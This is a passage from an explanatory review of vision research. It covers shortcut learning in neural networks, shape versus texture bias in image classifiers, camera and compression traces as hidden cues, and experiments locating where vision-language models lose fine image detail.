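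In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network over-relied on the circle when it was much bigger than the square, even if the circle's colour was a less reliable guide to the label. They found a similar effect with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds on the "wrong" background fell far more steeply than it would for the statistically best classifier. The network recognised those birds better when the background was shrunk or its colour removed. Texture and shape compete in a similar way in ordinary photographs.

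*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises as its correlation with the true label rises. A feature's availability in one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to its availability in another.

### A proof for the XOR problem

Most of the theory so far treats networks as linear or nearly linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) analyses a nonlinear network from its random starting weights to the end of training. Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

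The network has two layers with ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that it learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. They then followed training until the network had used as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. At that point, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions.

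Very early in training, the weight linking each unit to the shortcut and the weight linking it to the output come to have the same sign. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows by a constant factor per step. The XOR component can grow in the same way, but its initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 10 when d is 100. Soon the shortcut alone determines the network's answers on typical data. These examples then have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, and the growing shortcut suppresses the XOR component for the rest of the period that the proof covers.

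The theorem holds only under a demanding condition, that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log(d) as the inputs get longer. The later suppression depends on this condition, but the shortcut's early dominance does not. If the share stays fixed, the exceptions can eventually stop the shortcut's growth, as in the worked example. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, several units learned XOR around step 500, and the network came to classify both ordinary examples and exceptions correctly, although other units still carried the shortcut.

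LaBonte and Muthukumar study this case only through simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit. In that analysis, the XOR component grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR would take about three times as long to overtake the shortcut in the 1% case.

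### Where in the network the shortcut forms

A network that relies on a shortcut may still compute the intended feature somewhere in its layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts in four fairly small image models (VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and the transformer DeiT-Ti). They divided each model into six blocks and trained it on clean data and on data with a planted shortcut. The shortcuts were a faint digit in the corner of the image, the background behind a bird, and the link between gender and hair colour.

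The most reliable version of each shortcut raised error rates on clean test images from 2.0% to 19.9% for DeiT-Ti on the birds, and from 7.2% to 52.4% for VGG-11 on the images with the clearer digit.

To locate the damage, Tsoy and Konstantinov simultaneously trained pairs of networks that shared some blocks. The shared blocks learned from one kind of data, and the remaining blocks of one network learned from the other kind. When the early blocks learn from shortcut data and the later ones from clean data, the remaining error shows how much of the intended feature the early blocks have lost, which the researchers call forgetting. The reverse arrangement shows how much the early blocks contribute by making the shortcut easy to use, which the researchers call encoding.

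The models mostly encoded shortcuts before the final layer, at a depth that varied with the shortcut. In DeiT-Ti, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit. For gender and hair colour, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in all four models. This encoding presumably happened later because gender takes more processing to detect than a digit in a fixed place.

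The final layer, which turns the features into a label, accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the models and shortcuts. In DeiT-Ti with the corner digit, training only this layer on clean data removed about 80% of the extra errors, so the earlier layers had kept most of what the network needed to recognise the objects. In the warehouse example, this would correspond to a network that encodes information about the cable but doesn't use it.

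The models behind these figures had learned general features from ImageNet before they were trained on data containing the shortcut, which may be why they retained the intended features so well. No single block explained all the encoding or forgetting, and the blocks' separate contributions usually did not add up to the total.

### Is a shortcut only a feature that people dislike?

The word "shortcut" can seem to express people's objection to the feature a network used rather than a finding about the network, which did what it was trained to do. This is largely true of the stars and moons example. Location and shape fitted every training image equally well, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the network could not have inferred which one they wanted. They write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Some of the same researchers conclude in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that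 there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

The same problem can arise with animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, which experimenters at first mistook for fine colour discrimination. Smell worked perfectly well for getting through the maze, and was a shortcut only because the experimenters wanted to learn about colour vision.

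The objection is much weaker when the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. In the worked example and in the experiment with the blurred linear feature, the intended feature predicted the training labels better than the shortcut did, so calling the shortcut the worse rule doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The networks were able to learn the intended feature but relied on the shortcut instead. Many practical cases also include exceptions, such as the blond men, who were rare in the training data but not absent.

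When the training data contain no exceptions to a rule, they can't show whether the developer intended the system to learn that rule or a different one. Calling the rule a shortcut still makes a testable prediction that it will fail under certain conditions, which someone has to name. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Following the arrows works perfectly for anyone who only reads that book, but it fails in the first game without arrows. A developer who wants a system that can play such games must include some in the training data or the tests.

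Pezeshki and colleagues add that learning the arrows is a problem only because the network then stops learning, although the book also contains everything it needs to learn chess.

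## Which features do image classifiers rely on?

In most photographs of a cat, the outline, the fur and the background all indicate the same label, so accuracy on such photographs can't show which of these features a network uses. To find out, researchers edit images to make the features indicate different labels or to remove some of them.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In a cue-conflict test, two features of the same image point to different answers. The best-known example, which Robert Geirhos and others made for a 2019 study, has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People mostly went by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) recount in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

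Researchers usually sum up the answers in a shape-bias score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the number of trials in which a network matches the shape, divided by the number in which it matches either the shape or the texture. Texture bias is 1 minus shape bias. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports results for five networks on images that showed only an object's outer contour and a conflicting texture. On average, the networks matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so their shape bias was 35/62, or 56%, and their texture bias was 44%. These scores leave out the nearly 40% of trials in which the answer matched neither, so a network that matched the shape in 3.5% of trials and the texture in 2.7% would get the same scores.

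People's answers in that study matched the shape in 87% of trials, a higher share than the networks' shape and texture answers combined. The researchers had told people to name the shape but could not give the networks such an instruction. When asked to name the texture instead, people were right 56% of the time.

Earlier results looked contradictory. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to minute differences in shape. But in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the network VGG-19 on forty silhouettes, each covered in another object's texture. Its first answer matched the shape for only five of them, and the correct shape label ranked 209th on average.

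The two findings are compatible if networks rely more on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, than on global shape, the arrangement of ears, back and legs. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* proposes this distinction. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested it by rearranging animal silhouettes while preserving their local features. They concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to the whole configuration.

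### Outlines filled with crosses

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal iScience, between people and more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. The news agency dpa-AFX describes the study in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

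- Black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Isolated textures, such as a patch of fur, had no recognisable outline.
- Pictures filled with many small objects kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people, though dpa-AFX does not report by how much. The study's leader said people's ability to use global shape is still unmatched, according to ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* (2026).

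In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named the object easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode".

These labels are understandable, because all four are ImageNet categories and the network must pick from a fixed list even when an image combines a cat's outline with a surface that looks more like chain mail than fur. Like the elephant skin, the crosses therefore show which feature has more influence when shape and texture conflict. The plain silhouettes are better evidence that a network can't recognize objects by shape, because they contain no competing texture. Even so, a network trained on photographs may have processed few solid black shapes, while people have seen many in shadows, logos and road signs, so unfamiliarity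 could also explain the network's errors.

Networks trained on both images and text came considerably closer to people's overall hit rates than ordinary image classifiers did. They lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the conclusion that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. They point out that in the 2019 images, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. Area alone can make a network over-rely on a feature, as the circles and squares in the previous section showed. The texture also included colours and pieces of outline from the second object. Human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the categories, which may have biased them towards shape.

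Their own test weakens one feature at a time instead of setting features against each other. They tested 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They disrupted global shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

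| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffling than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. But the comparison is uneven. In a separate check, they measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A network that kept 80% of its accuracy with half the texture intact might still depend heavily on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds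 artificial block edges.

The table is also compatible with the iScience results. Burgert's study weakened each feature to test whether a network needs it when the others are present, while Kato's isolated features to test whether one is enough alone. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the nine pieces of Burgert's photographs were shuffled, so they barely needed global shape there, but they could still recognise Kato's silhouettes from the outline alone. The networks also coped with the shuffled pieces, but had much more trouble with the silhouettes.

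The two ResNet-50s have the same basic design, so the rise from 28% to 62% under the finer shuffling must come from training. The modern recipe included stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Some augmentations resemble the test edits, so part of the gain may come from training on similar images.

CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came closest to people in every column. Model size doesn't explain this, because ViT, DeiT and CLIP ViT each have 86.6 million parameters. Training on captions may not explain most of it either, since DeiT learned without them and kept 73% of its accuracy under the finer shuffling, compared with 76% for CLIP.

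Many other experiments have found that networks with higher benchmark accuracy also match people's answers more closely, including their errors. Larger models have often been more accurate, but they are usually also trained on more data and with a different method. Burgert and colleagues cite work by Muttenthaler and others that found training signals mattered more than model size for matching how people organise concepts.

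Researchers still disagree about how far training can reduce texture bias. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the bias is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information only from earlier layers to later ones. Kayyam concludes that more data and augmentation won't remove it, and that new designs must relate distant parts of an image to one another. An experiment described in the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes* counts against the strongest version of this claim. Feed-forward models at first failed to join separate line fragments into a contour as people do. They improved dramatically when the researchers changed the training data and made each successive layer take in a larger part of the image. The design mattered, as Kayyam argues, but the models needed no feedback connections.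 However, joining fragments into a contour is only one step towards recognising a whole animal.

### Cows, beaches and graffiti

A classifier can also get the right label without using the object at all. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. It then does well on other photographs of cows in pastures but may miss a cow on a beach, even though the animal looks the same.

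Objects in large image collections often appear with the same incidental features, as Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Invisible Shortcuts*. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on their sides, and in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, cardboard boxes often come with watermarks. A network trained on these images may answer "freight car" when shown only the graffiti. Removing the object is a stricter test than moving it to an unusual place, because a correct answer must then come from something else in the picture.

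Still, the background is often useful evidence. A blurred brown shape in a field is probably a cow, and people also use context this way. The background becomes a shortcut when a classifier gives it more weight than a clearly visible animal, as happened with the birds pasted onto the wrong landscape.

### Patterns that people cannot see

People can notice grass and graffiti when they inspect a collection of images, but other features are invisible at normal viewing size. Brightness can change slowly across an image, as in the shading on a wall, or alternate from one pixel to the next, which is the highest spatial frequency the image can hold.

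A network can easily detect a high-frequency pattern that is too faint for a person to see. Suppose a checkerboard pattern brightens half the pixels of a 512 by 512 image by one step on a 256-step scale, and darkens the other half by one step. The pattern adds 262,144 steps, one for each pixel, to the sum of the brightened pixels minus the sum of the darkened ones. Random noise with a typical size of five steps per pixel would contribute only about 2,560, because most of it cancels out. Networks consist largely of multiplications and sums, so they can learn this kind of calculation.

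Shortcuts based on frequency occur even in networks trained on all of ImageNet. Some rely on visible patterns, such as a zebra's stripes, which stand out when the image is broken down by frequency. Cameras and image software leave much fainter traces, and Stojnić and colleagues investigated when networks use these as shortcuts.

Researchers first tested whether vision encoders register traces of how a photo was processed or taken. For each encoder, they trained probes to predict processing labels, which included JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, or camera labels, which included make, aperture and exposure time. Probes on ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and FlexiViT encoders trained on ImageNet all performed well above chance.

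An encoder can register a trace without relying on it, so the researchers also tested whether traces interfered with recognizing an image's content. They labelled a test image by comparing it with the most similar images in a labelled collection. They gave images of the correct category the same JPEG settings as the test image and all others different settings, then reversed the arrangement. If an encoder ignored compression, its accuracy would be the same both times. To test the effect of cameras, they checked whether the encoder could match a smartphone photo to a digital camera photo with the same content, and how much its success depended on which kind of camera had taken the incorrect options.

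One experiment tested whether classifiers pick up JPEG settings because those settings correlate with image content. Researchers randomly assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They compressed a chosen share of the training images with their category's setting and the rest with a random one. When the share was zero, JPEG settings could barely be predicted from the output of a ResNet-50 trained on these images. As the share rose, the settings became easier to predict and interfered more with recognition. Strong links also lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same link. Weak links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy on the original images.

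The network's layers show the same change. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about image compression increased through the first three of five blocks and then declined, so the later layers had learned to discard it. When the researchers strongly linked compression to the image categories in the training data, this information increased through all five blocks. The network trained on that data also retained traces of resizing, which the researchers had not linked to the categories, so it had apparently learned to use low-level traces in general.

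Camera settings and topics are also linked in real image collections. In LAION, photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because sports photographers stand far from the players. The researchers trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images that differed in the strength of this link. The set with the strongest link consistently produced more interference, and the set with the weakest link usually produced less.

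Random blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale during training made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to the traces left by image processing and by cameras. They also raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces, which suggests that camera traces are not confined to the finest detail.

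### Is human vision the right standard?

Much of this research assumes that classifiers should use the same cues as people, and for everyday objects there are good reasons for this. People decide what counts as a cat, and dpa-AFX reports the argument that robots and cars must cope with fog, dusk and partly hidden objects, where people rely on the rough outline.

The best feature to rely on depends on the task, however. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their test in other fields, ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images relied heavily on texture, which makes sense because ploughed fields and housing estates differ more in surface pattern than in outline. Networks trained on medical images often relied on colour, which carries diagnostic information in skin and tissue images, though a medical network may also use cues that only identify the hospital. Burgert and colleagues cite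 a warning that making skin-lesion classifiers rely more on shape could be counterproductive. They also cite a 2024 study in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well ImageNet models generalise.

Human vision also involves texture-like processing. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, studied brain regions that respond to particular categories of object. Activity there distinguished between categories but not between a natural photograph and a scrambled image with the same visual features. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks were similarly insensitive to the scrambling. People notice it easily, so information about how the features are arranged must be available elsewhere in the brain. A network could therefore closely resemble one part of the human visual system without behaving like a person.

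Some tasks call for features that people can't see. Stojnić's networks with strong planted JPEG links distinguished AI-generated images from real photographs better than the same design trained on ordinary ImageNet, which averaged only 57.3% on this two-way choice.

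## Where does a vision-language model lose details of an image?

People ask vision-language models about details, such as how many legs an animal has or whether two lines cross, whereas an image classifier only has to pick a label. When the answer is wrong, either the vision encoder or the language model may have lost the detail, and researchers have to test both to find out which.

### Lines, circles and squares

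Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested four leading models of the time on seven tasks with simple shapes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 87% accuracy at judging whether two circles touched or overlapped, 57% at counting how many times two lines crossed, and 39% at counting overlapping circles. Across all seven tasks they averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78%.

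The models had no trouble with the shapes. Most did better when the researchers put more space between the shapes or letters, and some got nearly everything right. Standard benchmarks had not revealed the weakness. GPT-4o outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven of them but did worse on the tests with simple shapes.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained probes on the encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. The probes solved the circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had captured the information the tasks required.

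Later models improved unevenly. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 questions of 22 types that take little or no language to solve. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7 on it, below six-year-old children and far below the adult average of 94.1. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. On tracing lines through intersections, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most other models got nothing right. For the 2024 shape tasks, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* lists April 2026 scores of 61.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. These small open models did about as well as the commercial models of two years earlier.

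Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that had defeated the best models of 2025. It still rated their geometric reasoning on par with young children's. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed all 14 object-understanding tasks and 15 of 19 spatial tasks, but only 3 of 10 counting tasks. Ten tasks are too few to estimate counting accuracy precisely, and stronger models have come out since.

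Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) describes how University of Auckland researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tests that a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. The models recognised objects very well, even from an outline, but on more than a dozen simpler tests, such as comparing the lengths of lines, they did badly enough to meet the clinical threshold for a deficit. This combination is very rare in people. Katherine Storrs, the study's senior author, suggests that training captions often name objects but seldom describe the exact size and position of lines.

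### From pixels to words

Some details disappear before the image reaches the encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, takes images at a fixed size of 336 by 336 pixels (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026, *How Vision Becomes Language*). When a photograph 3,360 pixels wide is shrunk to that size, a mark 10 pixels wide becomes one pixel wide.

A 512 by 512 image divides into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. The encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B turns each patch into a list of 1,152 numbers, which is in principle enough to hold all 768 values. But which details it keeps depends on training, and many encoders are trained to match images with captions, a task that rarely requires exact positions.

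A connector, usually a small network, then converts the lists into tokens, the units the language model also uses for text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the connector also merges every 2 by 2 block of patches into one token, so 1,024 patches become 256 tokens.

The language model receives the image tokens, usually followed by the tokens of the question. Through attention, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the question does not affect the image tokens, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. Neither the encoder nor the language model's processing of the image tokens can prioritize the detail the user is asking about. When they put text before the image, the image tokens carried more useful information for three kinds of task.

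The model computes the first word of its answer from the numbers belonging to the last token of the prompt. Information about an ostrich's legs can affect that word only if attention carries it from the image tokens to the last token, either directly or through other tokens.

### Copying a coloured grid

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an image's detail reaches a model's answer. They gave models a 512 by 512 image of a grid whose cells were white, red or blue, and asked them to write the grid as numbers, with 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. The task needs almost no knowledge of the world, and a model cannot solve it from a few conspicuous parts of the image. The table shows the percentage of grids that each model copied without error.

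| Grid size | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 97.3 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 9 by 9 | 0 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 12 by 12 | 0 | 94.3 | 69.7 | 100 |
| 20 by 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.3 |
| 32 by 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact copying is a strict measure, since a model that got 99% of cells right, with its errors scattered at random, would copy only about 2% of 20 by 20 grids perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash copied none of the grids of that size perfectly but got 88% of their cells right. The scoring doesn't fully explain GPT-5-mini's collapse, because its share of correct cells also fell, from 99.9% at 6 by 6 to 66% at 9 by 9 and 42% at 12 by 12. Guessing would get 33% of cells right.

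The results for the largest grids are less informative because Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and 1,024 numbers with commas between them may not fit. They also told the models to return only the numbers, so the scores don't measure how well a model could do by working through the grid in stages.

The researchers examined two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to find where the information was lost. Neither model copied any 9 by 9 grid exactly. The researchers then trained probes on the output of each model's encoder, before the connector. On 32 by 32 grids, the InternVL probe got every cell right in all grids, and the Qwen probe did so in 96.2% of them.

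The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 8,000 grids, while the models had only written instructions. A probe also classifies each cell separately at a known position, whereas the model has to write a long series of numbers without losing its place. The probes' results show that the encoders recorded the colours, but not that the language model could have used this information without practice.

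Many of the language model's errors may come from losing its place in the grid. In both open models, errors generally became more common towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as the answer grew longer. Using more colours helped on some grids. On 6-by-6 grids, Qwen's share of correct cells rose from about 70% with three colours to 82% with ten. The probes did slightly worse with more colours, so the improvement did not come from the encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more colours provide more landmarks because fewer cells look alike.

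White cells show the same gap between what the encoder captures and what the model answers. White was the easiest colour for the probes, but on larger grids it was one of the first that the complete models got wrong. The language models may have learned to ignore white because it is usually empty background in documents and screenshots.

### Details that the encoder loses

The encoders also lose information on denser grids. At 64 by 64, four cells share each patch, and the probes recovered only 69% of cells for InternVL and 55% for Qwen. A cell inside one patch is also easier to recover than a cell of the same size split by a patch boundary. A small digit in a table might therefore become harder to read after the image shifts by a few pixels, though Zhang and colleagues tested only coloured cells. For each encoder, cells at certain positions were harder to recover, and these positions stayed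 the same whatever the number of colours.

A larger encoder does not always reduce the loss of detail. On 48 by 48 grids, a probe recovered 72% of cells from the 400-million-parameter encoder in the 8B and 32B Qwen3-VL models, but 82% from the 300-million-parameter encoder in the smaller Qwen models. InternVL3.5-38B has a far larger encoder than the 14B version, and its probe scores were higher. But the complete 38B model got only 40% of cells right on 12 by 12 grids, compared with 46% for the 14B model.

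Studies disagree about whether an encoder improves when developers train it further as part of a vision-language model. In Zhang's tests, this training raised the probe score for Qwen's encoder on 32 by 32 grids from 75% to 100%. But Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision 7B's original encoder, SigLIP, beat the further-trained version on all six of their tests, which included outlining objects and matching points between two photographs.

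Both findings may be right. Grids resemble the tables and charts that vision-language models train on, so the extra training may improve grid reading at the expense of other skills. Zhang's probes used the encoder's output before the connector, while Liu's tests used the output after it, so the connector may also have caused some of the loss that Liu and colleagues found.

### Repair and transfer in the language model

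The language model can make up for some weaknesses in the visual information it receives. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied four LLaVA-type models that share a CLIP encoder. They used 567 photographs of people and animals with labelled parts, such as a cat's ear. At each layer of the language model, they converted the numbers for the patches showing a part into a ranking of words and checked how high the part's name ranked. An ear is hard to identify without the rest of the cat, so they also blocked attention between the part and its surroundings.

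Blocking this attention only in the language model lowered the rankings slightly, which means that the encoder had already combined the ear with its context. Blocking it in both places lowered them sharply. When the block was only in the encoder, the rankings largely recovered in the later layers, because the language model combined the patches itself.

This kind of repair works for meaning that the model can reconstruct from other patches, but it can't restore a colour or a thin line that no patch recorded. It might make an unusual detail harder to detect if the language model fills in what normally belongs there. The experiment used ordinary animals and did not test this.

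Liu and colleagues followed the image tokens through the language model and found that information for outlining objects built up over roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then dropped steeply. This drop is not necessarily a loss, since the question's tokens may already have taken in the relevant information. Liu and colleagues also report that in 33.3% of the art-style questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception, the language model contained the right information but did not output it.

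Wu and colleagues tried to measure this transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At every layer, they divided the information that helps predict the answer into four parts: what only the image tokens hold, what only the question tokens hold, what both hold, and what becomes available only by combining them. At the last layer, about 6% of this information was in the image tokens alone and about 82% was in the question tokens alone.

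The 6% understates how much the image contributes to the answer, because the method counts as language any visual information that the question tokens have absorbed since the first layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models convert visual evidence into language early and then base their answers mostly on the result.

One of Wu and colleagues' experiments fits this conclusion poorly. In every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, they cut the attention that carries information from the image tokens to the question tokens. This should have shrunk the language share if it consisted largely of absorbed visual evidence, but the share changed by less than 10% on all six types of question and rose on three. They interpret the rise as compensation. It may also be that the method can't distinguish visual evidence from guesses based on the question. They warn against relying on the absolute values, which come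 after several rounds of approximation.

### Ostriches with three legs

A stricter test changes one detail in an image and checks whether the model's answer reflects the change. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit had changed a familiar number, such as an ostrich's legs from two to three. Other pairs involve chess pieces, flags and logos.

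Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 images, it gave the same answer for the edited version. Rewording the question as an instruction to count made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the language model's 36 layers to read a number from the last token of the prompt. They trained the probes on ordinary counting photographs, which didn't include altered images such as three-legged ostriches. In 49.8% of the cases where the model ended up with the familiar number, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In later layers, the familiar number replaced the true one as the most probable.

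In roughly half the failures, probes could read the correct count inside the model before it gave the wrong answer. In the other half, the probes found no such clear sign, and the information may never have reached the last token. The first group may also include some failures by chance, because the probe outputs fluctuated from layer to layer and a correct reading at a single layer was enough for inclusion.

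To find out where the edit starts to affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both images of a pair. They copied the last token's activations at one layer of the edited run into the same position in the normal run, then let the remaining layers continue. They measured how far the output moved towards the edited count using the difference between the two counts' logits, the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities.

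Swaps in the early and middle layers had little effect. The average shift was only 0.067 after layer 26, but jumped to 0.223 after layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the end. Swapping at points within layer 27 showed that almost the whole jump came from its attention step.

The final shift of 0.301, the full average effect of the edit on the model's output, is small. It multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by about 1.35. If the model had favoured two legs over three by 20 to 1, adding a leg to the picture would reduce those odds to about 15 to 1.

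Much of the edit's influence reaches the last token at layer 27, but this doesn't show that the model loses the third leg there. After an early swap, later layers can still take information from the normal image's tokens, which may cancel the swap. The experiment also covered only one small model. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B and found that changes in the probe readings consistently predicted changes in the answer only in the later layers, starting about 59% of the way through one model and 77% through the other.

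Training the 3B model's language part further on such pairs raised its accuracy on the analysed images from 11.6% to 65.2%. This suggests that the encoder was already supplying usable information. But the training images came from the same collection, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also tested for insensitivity to detail on twelve standard benchmarks. They blurred each image in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects had disappeared, and recorded whether the model's answer stayed the same at every step. On average, 32.2% of answers never changed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

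Requiring the same answer at every step rules out most coincidences. A model guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would match its original answer seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept answering that some cows were eating hay, when the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanations shifted from what was in the picture to what cows usually eat.

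RePOPE asks whether an object is present in an image. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks reward answers that don't change with visual detail.

The 93.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. The unchanged answers are the ones the model first gave for the sharp images, where 92.7% of all its answers were correct, so we should expect a similar figure. The criterion also guards against random guessing but not against a fixed default answer. A model could use the sharp image properly and say "no" whenever it can't make anything out, and all its original "no" answers would stay the same after blurring.

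The ostrich pairs avoid this problem because the edited image has a different correct answer, so a model that still gives the old answer is wrong. Blurring is still useful for finding questions worth testing this way. With the images removed entirely, the models still got more than a third of the questions right.

### Failing to see and failing to know

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image wrongly even when it has recognised what the image shows. A model asked where a moth comes from might not recognise the species, or might recognise it but not have learned where it lives. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a series of follow-up questions.

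The researchers first check whether the model recognises the subject of the picture. It must say yes when asked whether the picture shows, for example, a pale tussock moth, and no to three other names of the same kind. Random answers would pass one time in sixteen. If the model passes but gets the original question wrong, the researchers put the name into the question. A correct answer then means that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they count the fact as unknown to the model.

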